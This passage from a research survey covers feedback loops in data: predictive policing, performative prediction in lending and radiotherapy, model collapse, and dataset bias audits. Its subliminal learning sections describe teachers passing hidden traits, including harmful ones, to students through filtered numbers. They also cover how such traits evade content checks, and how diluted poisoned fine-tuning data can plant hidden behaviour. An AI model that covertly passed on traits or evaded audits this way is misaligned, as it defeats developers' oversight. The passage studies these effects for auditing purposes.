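The correction requires knowing the probability of visiting each district, which crime records don't contain. It also assumes that a visit is equally good at revealing crime everywhere. If officers in A search more people per visit, they will find more crime there even if the crime rates are equal, and the correction will preserve that error. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work when discoveries and reports don't follow the true crime rate.

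### Evidence from three cities

Three studies have examined whether PredPol's method treats racial groups differently. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied the method to police records of drug crime in Oakland. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore.

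| City | Crime data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Police records of drug crime | Places the algorithm would target, against estimated drug use | Black residents targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, despite similar drug use |
| Los Angeles | Reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars | Days with the algorithm's map, against days with a police analyst's map | No significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests |
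| Baltimore | All recorded crime, or only aggravated assault | The algorithm, against two simpler ways of finding hot spots | The racial gap in patrols grew in some scenarios and shrank in others |

The main Oakland result is good evidence that an algorithm can reproduce a pattern in police records that differs from the pattern of the crime. Two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, while a national health survey, combined with a model of Oakland's population, suggested that drug use was fairly even. The result is not evidence of feedback, because Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on crimes that police had actually recorded and, as The Markup (2021) points out, no police force had used the study's predictions.

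Lum and Isaac then simulated feedback by assuming that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them. They added these crimes to the data the algorithm used for its next predictions. Its predictions for those places rose further and further above its predictions elsewhere. This shows what would happen if patrols led police to discover 20% more crimes, but not whether they do.

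Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that people don't always use drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the researchers chose drug crime because surveys offer an independent measure of it. About 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than dealing, so people's homes are a reasonable guide to where the crimes occur. Lum also notes that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. This is correct, since the simulation uses only the police records and the 20%.

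The Los Angeles trial has the opposite strengths, because officers received the maps and made real arrests. Each day in three police divisions between 2011 and 2013, officers were randomly given a map from either the algorithm or an analyst. Each map marked 20 boxes, each 500 feet square. The algorithm's boxes had roughly twice as many arrests as the analyst's, but also roughly twice as much crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly, either inside the boxes (p = 0.40) or in the divisions as a whole (p = 0.70).

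These p-values do not establish that the maps had equal effects, since the trial could have missed a small difference. The trial also used analysts as the comparison, and they might have sent police to the same neighbourhoods for the same bad reasons. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders conducted the study. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* adds that an earlier paper on the field trials had several authors with a financial stake in the company. These ties to the company do not refute the result, but they are reasons to want a replication.

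The trial was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. The maps alternated within each division, so crimes recorded on the algorithm's days and the analysts' days became part of the same history, and any distortion that built up over months would affect both. A better test would give some divisions only the algorithm's maps and others only the analysts' maps for several years. The algorithm's inputs were also mostly crimes reported by the public, which should weaken the loop. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for systems trained on arrests or on crimes that officers have more discretion to pursue.

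Patrols may also deter crime, an effect that the urn leaves out. At the average patrol time, crime in Los Angeles fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', although the difference could be due to chance. If police prevent crimes in the places they visit most, those places will produce fewer records, which counteracts the drift.

Semsar and colleagues simulated the loop for 300 days from January 2019, using Baltimore's real crime records to represent all crime. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, so the chance that at least one of k officers detected it was 1 − 0.5^k. The team ran eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

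With PredPol, patrols became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios, but the racial gaps did not always grow. The gap in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods grew in only four scenarios, and the gap in police relative to crime grew in six. When the algorithm used only aggravated assaults, patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes they usually shifted towards white ones. Whenever a racial gap narrowed, police had started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's, so in a longer simulation the gap might have grown again in the opposite direction.

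PredPol had smaller racial gaps on average than the simpler methods in most scenarios, though its gaps often grew faster. A city that dropped PredPol and went back to ordinary hot-spot maps might therefore do no better.

The Baltimore study is evidence that feedback does not always amplify the original bias at a steady rate. It can't show how biased Baltimore's policing is, because it treats the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. It also gives residents everywhere the same probability of reporting a crime and leaves out deterrence.

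### When predictions change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that change the data in any way, including the outcome. They call a prediction performative if acting on it affects what it predicts. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data D(θ), and its average error on those data is

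performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces. Retraining a stable model on that data gives back the same model.

Suppose a bank lends to two equally large groups. On ordinary terms, 70% of group A and 30% of group B repay. The bank gives lower interest rates to people it expects to repay, which makes repayment easier, and higher rates to everyone else. If it predicts rates of 50% + d for A and 50% − d for B, the actual rates are

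50% ± (20% + 0.2 × d)

This example adapts one from Perdomo and colleagues to lending. The bank starts with a model trained on ordinary loans and retrains it after each round.

| | Predicted for A and B | Actual for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% |
| Second model | 74% and 26% | 74.8% and 25.2% |
| Third model | 74.8% and 25.2% | 74.96% and 25.04% |
| Stable model | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% |

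The stable model exactly predicts repayment on the terms the bank offers. It has no learned bias in that sense, and an audit of the latest loans would find nothing wrong. But the gap between the groups has grown from 40 to 50 percentage points, and the model's predictions are five points too high for A and five points too low for B as estimates of repayment on ordinary terms.

The bank could use a more accurate model than the stable one. Predictions of 83% and 17% would lead to actual rates of about 77% and 23%. These predictions are wrong for both groups, yet the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183, because moving the groups' actual rates further apart makes each person's outcome easier to predict. A bank that cared only about accuracy after deployment would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the difference between the groups.

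In this example, each retraining brings the model five times closer to the stable one. In general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

εβ/γ

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves. Retraining converges if this number is below 1.

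*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that if the predictions have stronger effects, a single stable model may not exist or may be hard to compute. A decision-maker can still achieve stability by choosing at random among several models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that such a mixture can be turned into a single stable model under the earlier, stricter conditions.

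### Retraining on accepted applicants only

The lending example assumes that the bank learns whether each person repays. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies what happens if the bank lends only to people with high enough scores and retrains only on those loans.

In the simplest example, every applicant would repay, and nine out of ten are type 1 while the rest are type 2. The model can rate the types equally or rate type 2 higher, but it can't rate type 1 higher. Raising one type's score lowers the other's. With complete data, the model does best by rating everyone equally.

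Suppose the first model slightly prefers type 2 applicants, so only they get loans, and all of them repay. Retraining on these loans makes the preference as strong as the model allows, and the bank confidently rejects nine-tenths of the applicants who would have repaid. Its records contain no errors and no defaults. The predictions haven't changed anyone's ability to repay, so selective labels alone caused the failure.

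The example is artificial because few real models have such a restriction. A more flexible model might make no firm prediction about type 1, but it too would lack recent data on those applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues try to limit the damage by training the model against a pessimistic estimate of its loss on rejected applicants. They use accepted applicants with similar characteristics to calculate a range for each rejected applicant's probability of repaying. The range is narrow if repayment changes only gradually from one kind of applicant to the next. In a simulation of lending with credit scores, their method stayed closer than competing methods to the stable model that full data would have produced.

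Calculating the range requires knowing how quickly repayment can change between similar people. When the bank uses a fixed cut-off, this can't be determined from the accepted loans alone. The main experiments use an assumed value, and another experiment estimates it by accepting a few applicants at random.

### Prognoses that make themselves true

Performative predictions are especially dangerous in medicine, where a prognosis can determine who gets treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and, because of that harm, become better at ranking them by risk.

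Their example is radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital that used to treat everyone decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. In a hypothetical version with 100 patients of each kind:

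| | Everyone treated | Only patients with slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Alive after six months, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 more patients to die within six months and helps nobody live longer. Yet the AUC rises, because the patients the model predicted would die early now die even earlier.

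A beneficial model can lose accuracy for the same reason. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. If doctors use a model to find the high-risk patients and an effective drug reduces their heart attacks from 40 to 15, the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw the model.

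Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates, is more sensitive to the change. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. Calibration also fails when a model helps, as in the heart attack example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, because either doctors treated patients as before or the change in treatment had no effect.

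Retraining would hide the harm, because a model trained on the latest patients would correctly predict 20% survival for those with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would continue to deny them radiotherapy. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the harmful policy would be stable.

These proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In that case, the change in AUC is informative to someone who also knows the old policy. For example, if the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good prospects, a rise in AUC means the new policy did harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated policies to later work.

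The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but doctors do make decisions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to every patient whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, it may never discover that better machines could now save some of them.

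Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best evidence about such a model would come from giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They note that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses on predictive performance, and tracking that would not reliably detect this kind of harm.

### Snapshots and logs

How much an auditor can learn about a feedback loop depends on whether they have one snapshot of the data, several from different times, or a log of people's decisions.

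| Example | One recent snapshot | Snapshots from before and after deployment | Log of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two districts with equal crime | More crime on record in A | The same split each time | More visits to A, but equal crime per visit |
| Loans | 75% of A and 25% of B repay | The gap grew from 40 to 50 points | B paid higher interest |
| Radiotherapy | 20% survival with fast-growing tumours | Survival fell from 40% | These patients stopped getting radiotherapy |

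In all three cases, a single snapshot could have an innocent explanation. District A could have more crime, group B could be worse at repaying on any terms, and the tumours could be that deadly. A file with dated rows can serve as several snapshots, but only if it goes back far enough. Someone who started collecting the bank's data after its model had become stable would see the same 50-point gap every year.

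Comparing snapshots from before and after deployment is a better way to detect a change than to find its cause. Survival might have fallen because a new group of patients arrived or the hospital lost staff. In the urn example, nothing changes, so a longer series of snapshots only makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

Data from before and after deployment are sometimes enough to separate the model's effect from other influences. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) treats the world with the model and the world without it as two settings of the same causal system. Under suitable assumptions, outcomes recorded after deployment, together with other variables recorded in both periods, show what the outcomes would have been without the model. The framework can therefore measure the effect of deploying a model. That effect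 is undefined in Perdomo and colleagues' framework, which always assumes that some model is in use.

A log is the most useful of the three if it contains the prediction, the action people took and the probability of that action. An auditor with the visit probabilities could apply Ensign and colleagues' correction to the crime records. A log of only the visits on which officers found a crime would not be enough, because it would have the same gap as the crime file.

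Even a complete log contains no outcomes for actions that nobody took. To learn about a district that officers never visit, police would have to send some patrols there.

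## Training on data written by other models

A model can also shape later datasets without anyone acting on its predictions, because developers train new models on what older ones produce. In distillation, developers do this on purpose, training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, often to get a cheaper model with similar abilities. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models also filter training text and choose the better of two answers.

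Model output also gets into training sets by accident. *ForTIFAI* (2025) notes that machines now write a growing share of the text on the web, and that this text is often hard to tell from human writing. Developers who collect web pages may therefore collect their own model's output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) mentions that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations to avoid training on them later.

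### Generated labels can exaggerate a difference

Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of women who work in health care. Two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the photos shows which women are which. A model that always picks the more likely tag would call them all nurses and be right 67% of the time, the best possible score. A model that assigned the tags at random in the original proportions would be right only 56% of the time.

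Suppose a website starts with 900 photos that people tagged correctly. In each round, people correctly tag 300 more and a newly retrained model tags 600.

| Share of photos tagged "nurse" | Model picks the likelier tag | Model keeps the original proportions |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 67% | 67% |
| After one round | 78% | 67% |
| After five rounds | 85% | 67% |
| In the long run | 89% | 67% |

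The more accurate model distorts the data, and the less accurate one preserves the proportions. Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on the damage. If a newly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, and each round adds m examples from people and k from the model, then

gap between the model's bias and the original data's ≤ δ × (m + k)/m

Here (m + k)/m is 3, so if δ is two percentage points, the gap is at most six points, no matter how many rounds follow. The bound is not useful for the model that calls everyone a nurse, because that model's δ is too large.

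In experiments that trained models on model outputs, gender bias grew in a model that labels what people in photos are doing, and text models became more toxic and repetitive. Text models that sampled their words were much more stable than those that searched for the most probable sentence.

### Rare cases can vanish

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose the variety of the original data. According to a summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events disappear first, and later the output narrows until it no longer reflects the original data.

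Suppose one medical record in 100 describes a rare disease, and each new model learns only from 100 records that the previous model generated. There is a 37% chance that the first batch contains no case of the disease, in which case no later model will produce one. A disease that affects 20% of patients is almost certain to appear in that batch. If the rare disease is missing from the last batch, an auditor who has only that batch can't tell whether the original records included it.

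Whether real data prevent collapse depends partly on how developers use them. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes proofs that replacing all the data in each round leads to collapse, while adding generated data to the old data can keep models stable. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that adding data this way only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop models from improving. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse, since a model that has stopped improving may still be useful.

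*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports a proof that the share of real data must stay high enough to prevent collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) found an exception for data that follow a normal distribution, where collapse is avoidable even as the share of real data falls towards zero, and the developer doesn't need to know which data are real. This is encouraging for anyone who trains on web data, but the result may not hold for language, which is much more complicated than a normal distribution.

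Gaps between demographic groups can grow before a model shows any other sign of collapse. Sierra Wyllie and colleagues warned in 2024 that training on synthetic data amplifies bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on generated versions of a collection of short biographies. Demographic gaps widened even as the models got better at predicting text, so a developer who monitored only general quality would have missed the problem.

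### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment had five steps:

1. Instruct a teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love owls.
2. Ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a student, another copy of GPT-4.1 without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
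5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher chose owls 12% of the time. Harmful traits also passed to students, and one student recommended eliminating humanity.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, replicated the effect with models that anyone can download. In one test, Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in 78% of answers after training on a Trump-loving teacher's numbers, against 0.06% for the control. But the results varied. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the numbers meant to promote them, and another model, Ministral, hardly changed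 at all.

A student can also learn to treat groups differently. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's. The successful set-ups used either 90,000 lists with the teacher's probabilities for each next token or 4.5 million lists without them, compared with the usual 10,000 lists.

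### Looking for the trait in the data

Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the data and also showed the data to a model as examples in its prompt. Neither method revealed the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, but its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

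The numbers do differ, though. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in another family, OLMo. A slight preference for certain numbers could be too weak to identify any single list but still add up over thousands of them. An auditor might notice that one number is unusually common but would have no reason to connect it with owls.

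An auditor who has the model can do better. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the instruction that best explains the data. For a candidate instruction s,

average error in predicting the teacher's answers = constant + D(s)

where D(s) measures how far the model's answers under s differ from its answers under the teacher's real instruction. D(s) is zero for the real instruction and, under mild conditions, positive for every other. Nobody can check every possible instruction, so their method, SALVE, looks for a good approximation. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven existing methods never did, and an eighth succeeded in 7 runs.

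Examining the student model only after training is less reliable. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) could almost always detect a preference for a particular word this way, but not a broader behaviour.

### Why the starting model matters

A toy model with two adjustable weights, a and b, shows how training on numbers can change a model's preference for owls. Both weights start at zero. The model's preference for owls is a, and the number it writes is 2a + b. A developer creates the teacher model by raising a to 1, which also changes the number it writes from 0 to 2.

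The developer then trains a student, which starts from the original weights, to write 2. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its influence on the number, so a rises to 0.8 and b to 0.4. The student now writes 2 and has most of the teacher's preference for owls.

If a different model writes 2b − a instead, training it to write 2 moves a to −0.4 and b to 0.8, so it acquires an aversion to owls from the same data.

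Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, and the teacher has moved only slightly from them, then one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs can't take the student in the opposite direction from the teacher. This is true whatever the inputs are. In symbols, with the changes in the weights as vectors,

student's change · teacher's change ≥ 0

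In the toy example, this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.8.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, point out that the theorem covers a single step, while real training takes many. They tested multi-step training on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The students saw only random noise and learned to match three of the teacher's outputs that were unrelated to digits. They still recognised digits with 55% accuracy, against about 10% by chance. When the researchers removed the part of each update that also improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the students matched the three outputs just as well.

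The theorem also doesn't show that transfer requires shared starting weights. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models with different starting weights, though it was weaker. They measured it by counting the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student. Earlier experiments had suggested that shared weights were necessary, because the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen.

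| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

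Every row has more such students than chance would explain. Still, a developer can greatly reduce the risk by using a teacher from another model family.

What the student learns is less clear. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed addition to a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour. In their experiments, students did not pick up preferences that such a vector couldn't produce in the original model. However, Hadley and Gultepe, using other models, found this pattern when they biased the teacher with a steering vector but not when they biased it with an instruction.

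### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, an efficient training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time with the best training step size for each LoRA add-on, and found that the smallest add-ons produced the most transfer. After training on a cat-loving teacher's numbers, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights can also transfer the trait, but it takes far more data. Tang and colleagues also got transfer in a small model without LoRA, so LoRA strengthens the effect but isn't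 its only cause.

Nief and colleagues also found that one student named wolves 50% of the time when it had the same standing instruction as in training, but only 13% of the time without it, close to the untrained model's 9%. A developer who tested the student without the instruction could easily have missed its preference for wolves.

These traits don't seem to keep getting stronger over repeated rounds of training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study of seven traits in which they usually faded or held steady, and the few that grew stronger did so as the model's writing got worse.

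### A missing fact about the model

Exaggerated tags and diseases that disappear from the records are familiar kinds of failure. The first is a problem with a proxy, since a model's tag stands in for a woman's real job, and the second is a gap in the sample. In both cases, the auditor lacks a fact about the world that someone could find by asking the women or examining patients.

Subliminal learning is different because a list of random numbers has no correct continuation for the teacher to get wrong. The student may continue such lists well and show the bias only when someone asks about animals or uses a woman's name. To predict the bias, an auditor needs to know which model a developer will train on the lists, because in the toy example the same data produced a preference in one model and an aversion in another.

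No survey of the world would reveal this, but the developer already has the model. SALVE works because the dataset and the model together contain enough information to suggest the teacher's instruction. By contrast, no analysis of the hospital's 2,000 rows could establish whether group B was healthier. Hu and colleagues' proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered answers from the same model the auditor uses, so its guarantee does not extend to a real dataset of unknown origin.

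### Would knowing the source be enough?

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) suggests tracking provenance (the record of where data came from) and testing the model that generated the data, because checking the content is not enough. In its experiments, a teacher model's preference for dolphins passed to student models through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. The effect was about as strong when the text contradicted the preference.

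Recording provenance would solve most of the problem with the photo tags. If a column showed who assigned each tag, an auditor would find 67% nurses among the people's tags and 100% among the model's. Provenance also helps with the owl numbers, because a developer who knows that GPT-4.1 wrote them can avoid training GPT-4.1 on them or test the teacher first. The test has to look for the right trait, though, since the teacher that answered in French would pass any test that included no women's names.

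Selecting existing data can also pass on a trait, even if nobody wrote or changed an answer to promote it. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also studied, researchers start with an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. They keep the pairs for which an instruction such as "you love owls" would most increase a model's preference for the answer already marked as better. A student trained on these pairs can acquire the trait described in the instruction.

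In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed the favourite animal a model named without using a teacher model. They generated truly random numbers, estimated how each would affect the model's choice, and made the training process ignore some of them. The most effective numbers differed between models, even between models trained by the same recipe from different random starting points. The work is preliminary, but it suggests that even a complete and honest account of who produced the data could omit the cause of a learned preference. The account would also have to cover who selected the data, which model they used to select it, and what the training process ignored.

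Checking each source separately is not enough either. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden behaviour once a developer adds clean data.

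## Tests of dataset audits on planted and real biases

Nobody has a complete list of the biases in real data, so it is hard to say how often dataset audits find them. Researchers can get around this by planting a bias in an existing dataset through known damage, then checking how a model trained on it treats different groups and whether an audit detects the bias.

### Missing people and wrong labels

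*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* uses seven datasets common in fairness research. Five are tables about income, reoffending, crime, employment and credit, and two are collections of medical images. The experiments either removed members of a disadvantaged group from each dataset's training data or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged.

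A positive label meant that an image showed disease or, in the tabular data, that a person had a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. The researchers measured the gap in true positive rates: the share of actual positives that the model correctly classifies in the advantaged group minus the share in the other group. The figures below are averages over ten runs. One dataset appears twice because the researchers used it with two groups.

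| Positive label, disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| High income, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Low crime, communities not classed as white | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Employed, people not classed as white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
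| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Disease on a chest X-ray, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Tumour in a skin photo, people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing every woman from the X-ray training set raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06. Flipping all the women's positive labels raised it to 0.48, because the model then recognised only 3% of the disease in women. Few real datasets are as bad as either of these. Even flipping one label in five widened the gap more than removing women altogether, although the model recognised about the same share of the disease in women in both cases (40% and 39%).

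The row on reoffending is misleading. Flipping every positive label seems to have narrowed the gap slightly, but only because the model became much worse for both groups. Among people who did not reoffend, the share it classified correctly fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The inputs in that dataset predict race poorly, so the model couldn't confine the errors to one group. In the X-ray data, a network could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly, and results for men did not suffer.

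The researchers conclude that the field overemphasises under-representation in training data, but warn against using this as an excuse to neglect inclusion. The conclusion seems right for most of these datasets, but the experiment tested only one kind of missing data. It removed whole groups, so people's outcomes did not affect whether they were left out, as they did for the uninsured patients who see a doctor only when they are ill. Removing a group also does little harm if the same inputs predict the outcome equally well in both groups, and this varies. For women's incomes, the gap more than doubled with one type of model and tripled, from 0.10 to 0.30, with another.

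The researchers also combined the two kinds of damage. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of the labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out entirely gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence that leaving people out is better, but stronger evidence that adding people with faulty labels does not help much. The researchers recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups to test models rather than to train them.

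### Three measures that need only the dataset

An auditor usually has no undamaged test set. The researchers therefore proposed three measures that they could calculate from the damaged data alone. With A for the advantaged group and B for the disadvantaged one, the first is

representation difference = A's share of the data − B's share of the data

The second is meant to detect biased labels. The auditor trains a model on part of the dataset and checks how well its scores separate positives from negatives in the rest:

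separation difference = ½ × (within-group difference + cross-group difference)

within-group difference = AUC in A − AUC in B

cross-group difference = AUC for A's positives against B's negatives − AUC for B's positives against A's negatives

Wrong labels should make a group harder to predict, which would lower the AUCs that involve B's positives. The third measure is the AUC of a model trained to identify the group from the other inputs.

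The researchers then planted each bias at several strengths. To make the group easier to identify, they added a column of group membership with random noise added. In nearly every dataset, each measure rose with the bias it was designed for and stayed roughly level when they planted the other biases. The exception was the separation difference in the reoffending data, which barely changed even when they flipped 95% of the positive labels.

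They call the three measures together a Data Bias Profile and describe it as a prototype. In one demonstration, the profile suggested that removing inputs that reveal marital status would help with the income data, but that removing inputs that reveal race would not help with the employment data. As the profile suggested, dropping the single most revealing column made the income model much fairer and hardly changed the employment model.

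The profile has no thresholds, so it can rank datasets but can't say whether one is acceptable.

It also reports considerable label bias against unmarried people in the income data, where nobody had planted any. Some of the labels could be wrong, but the income gap between the groups could also explain the result. In this dataset, 45% of married people have a high income, compared with 7% of unmarried people, so an accurate model will often give a married person with a low income a higher score than an unmarried person with a high one. This raises the cross-group difference even if every recorded income is correct.

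### A label bias that is easy to predict

The paper gives no rule for choosing which labels to flip, so the choice was presumably random. Random errors make labels harder to predict, and the separation difference detects this. But people often mislabel in consistent ways. For example, doctors might diagnose patients in group B only when the illness is more severe.

The researchers did not test this, but an invented example shows what would happen. Suppose groups A and B each have ten people, with symptom severity ranging from 1 to 10. Everyone at 6 or above is ill. The dataset contains many copies of these 20 people, and the model's inputs include severity and enough information to identify the group.

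| How doctors label group B | Marked ill in A | Marked ill in B | Ill people with a wrong label | Separation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| They miss 40% of ill people at random | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 | 0.07 |
| They require a severity of 8 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 | 0 |

If doctors miss people at random, the model learns that 60% of the people in group B with a severity of 6 or more are marked ill. It gives all of them a score of 0.6, including the two whom doctors missed. Each person marked ill in group B therefore scores higher than five of the seven people not marked ill and ties with the other two. Counting a tie as half, the AUC in group B is 6/7, or 0.86, compared with 1 in group A. Both cross-group AUCs are 1, so the separation difference is half the gap of 0.14 between the two groups' AUCs, or 0.07.

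If doctors require a severity of 8, the model can learn their rule exactly. Every AUC is then 1 and the separation difference is zero, although just as many ill people have the wrong label. The model will classify people in group B with a severity of 6 or 7 as healthy with high confidence.

The measure can also fail when the errors are random. If the model can't infer the group from the inputs, it gives everyone at 6 or above a score of 0.8. The AUC in group B is still 0.86, but the people whom doctors missed now score as high as anyone in A, so the AUC for A's positives against B's negatives is also 0.86 and the two halves of the measure cancel out. This may partly explain why the measure barely changed in the reoffending data. It can't be the whole explanation, because the measure rose in the employment data, where race is no easier to infer from the inputs.

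The measure can also raise false alarms. The dataset with random errors could equally be an accurate record of a disease that severity predicts less well in group B, where only three of the five people with severe symptoms are ill. As with the hospital's 2,000 rows, the same data can have either origin, and the measure would be 0.07 in both cases. The researchers list as a limitation that it may be impossible to distinguish a biased dataset from an accurate one that reflects real differences between groups.

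An auditor could still notice that doctors marked 50% of group A and 30% of group B as ill, and ask the doctors how they make the diagnosis.

### Finding shortcuts in medical data

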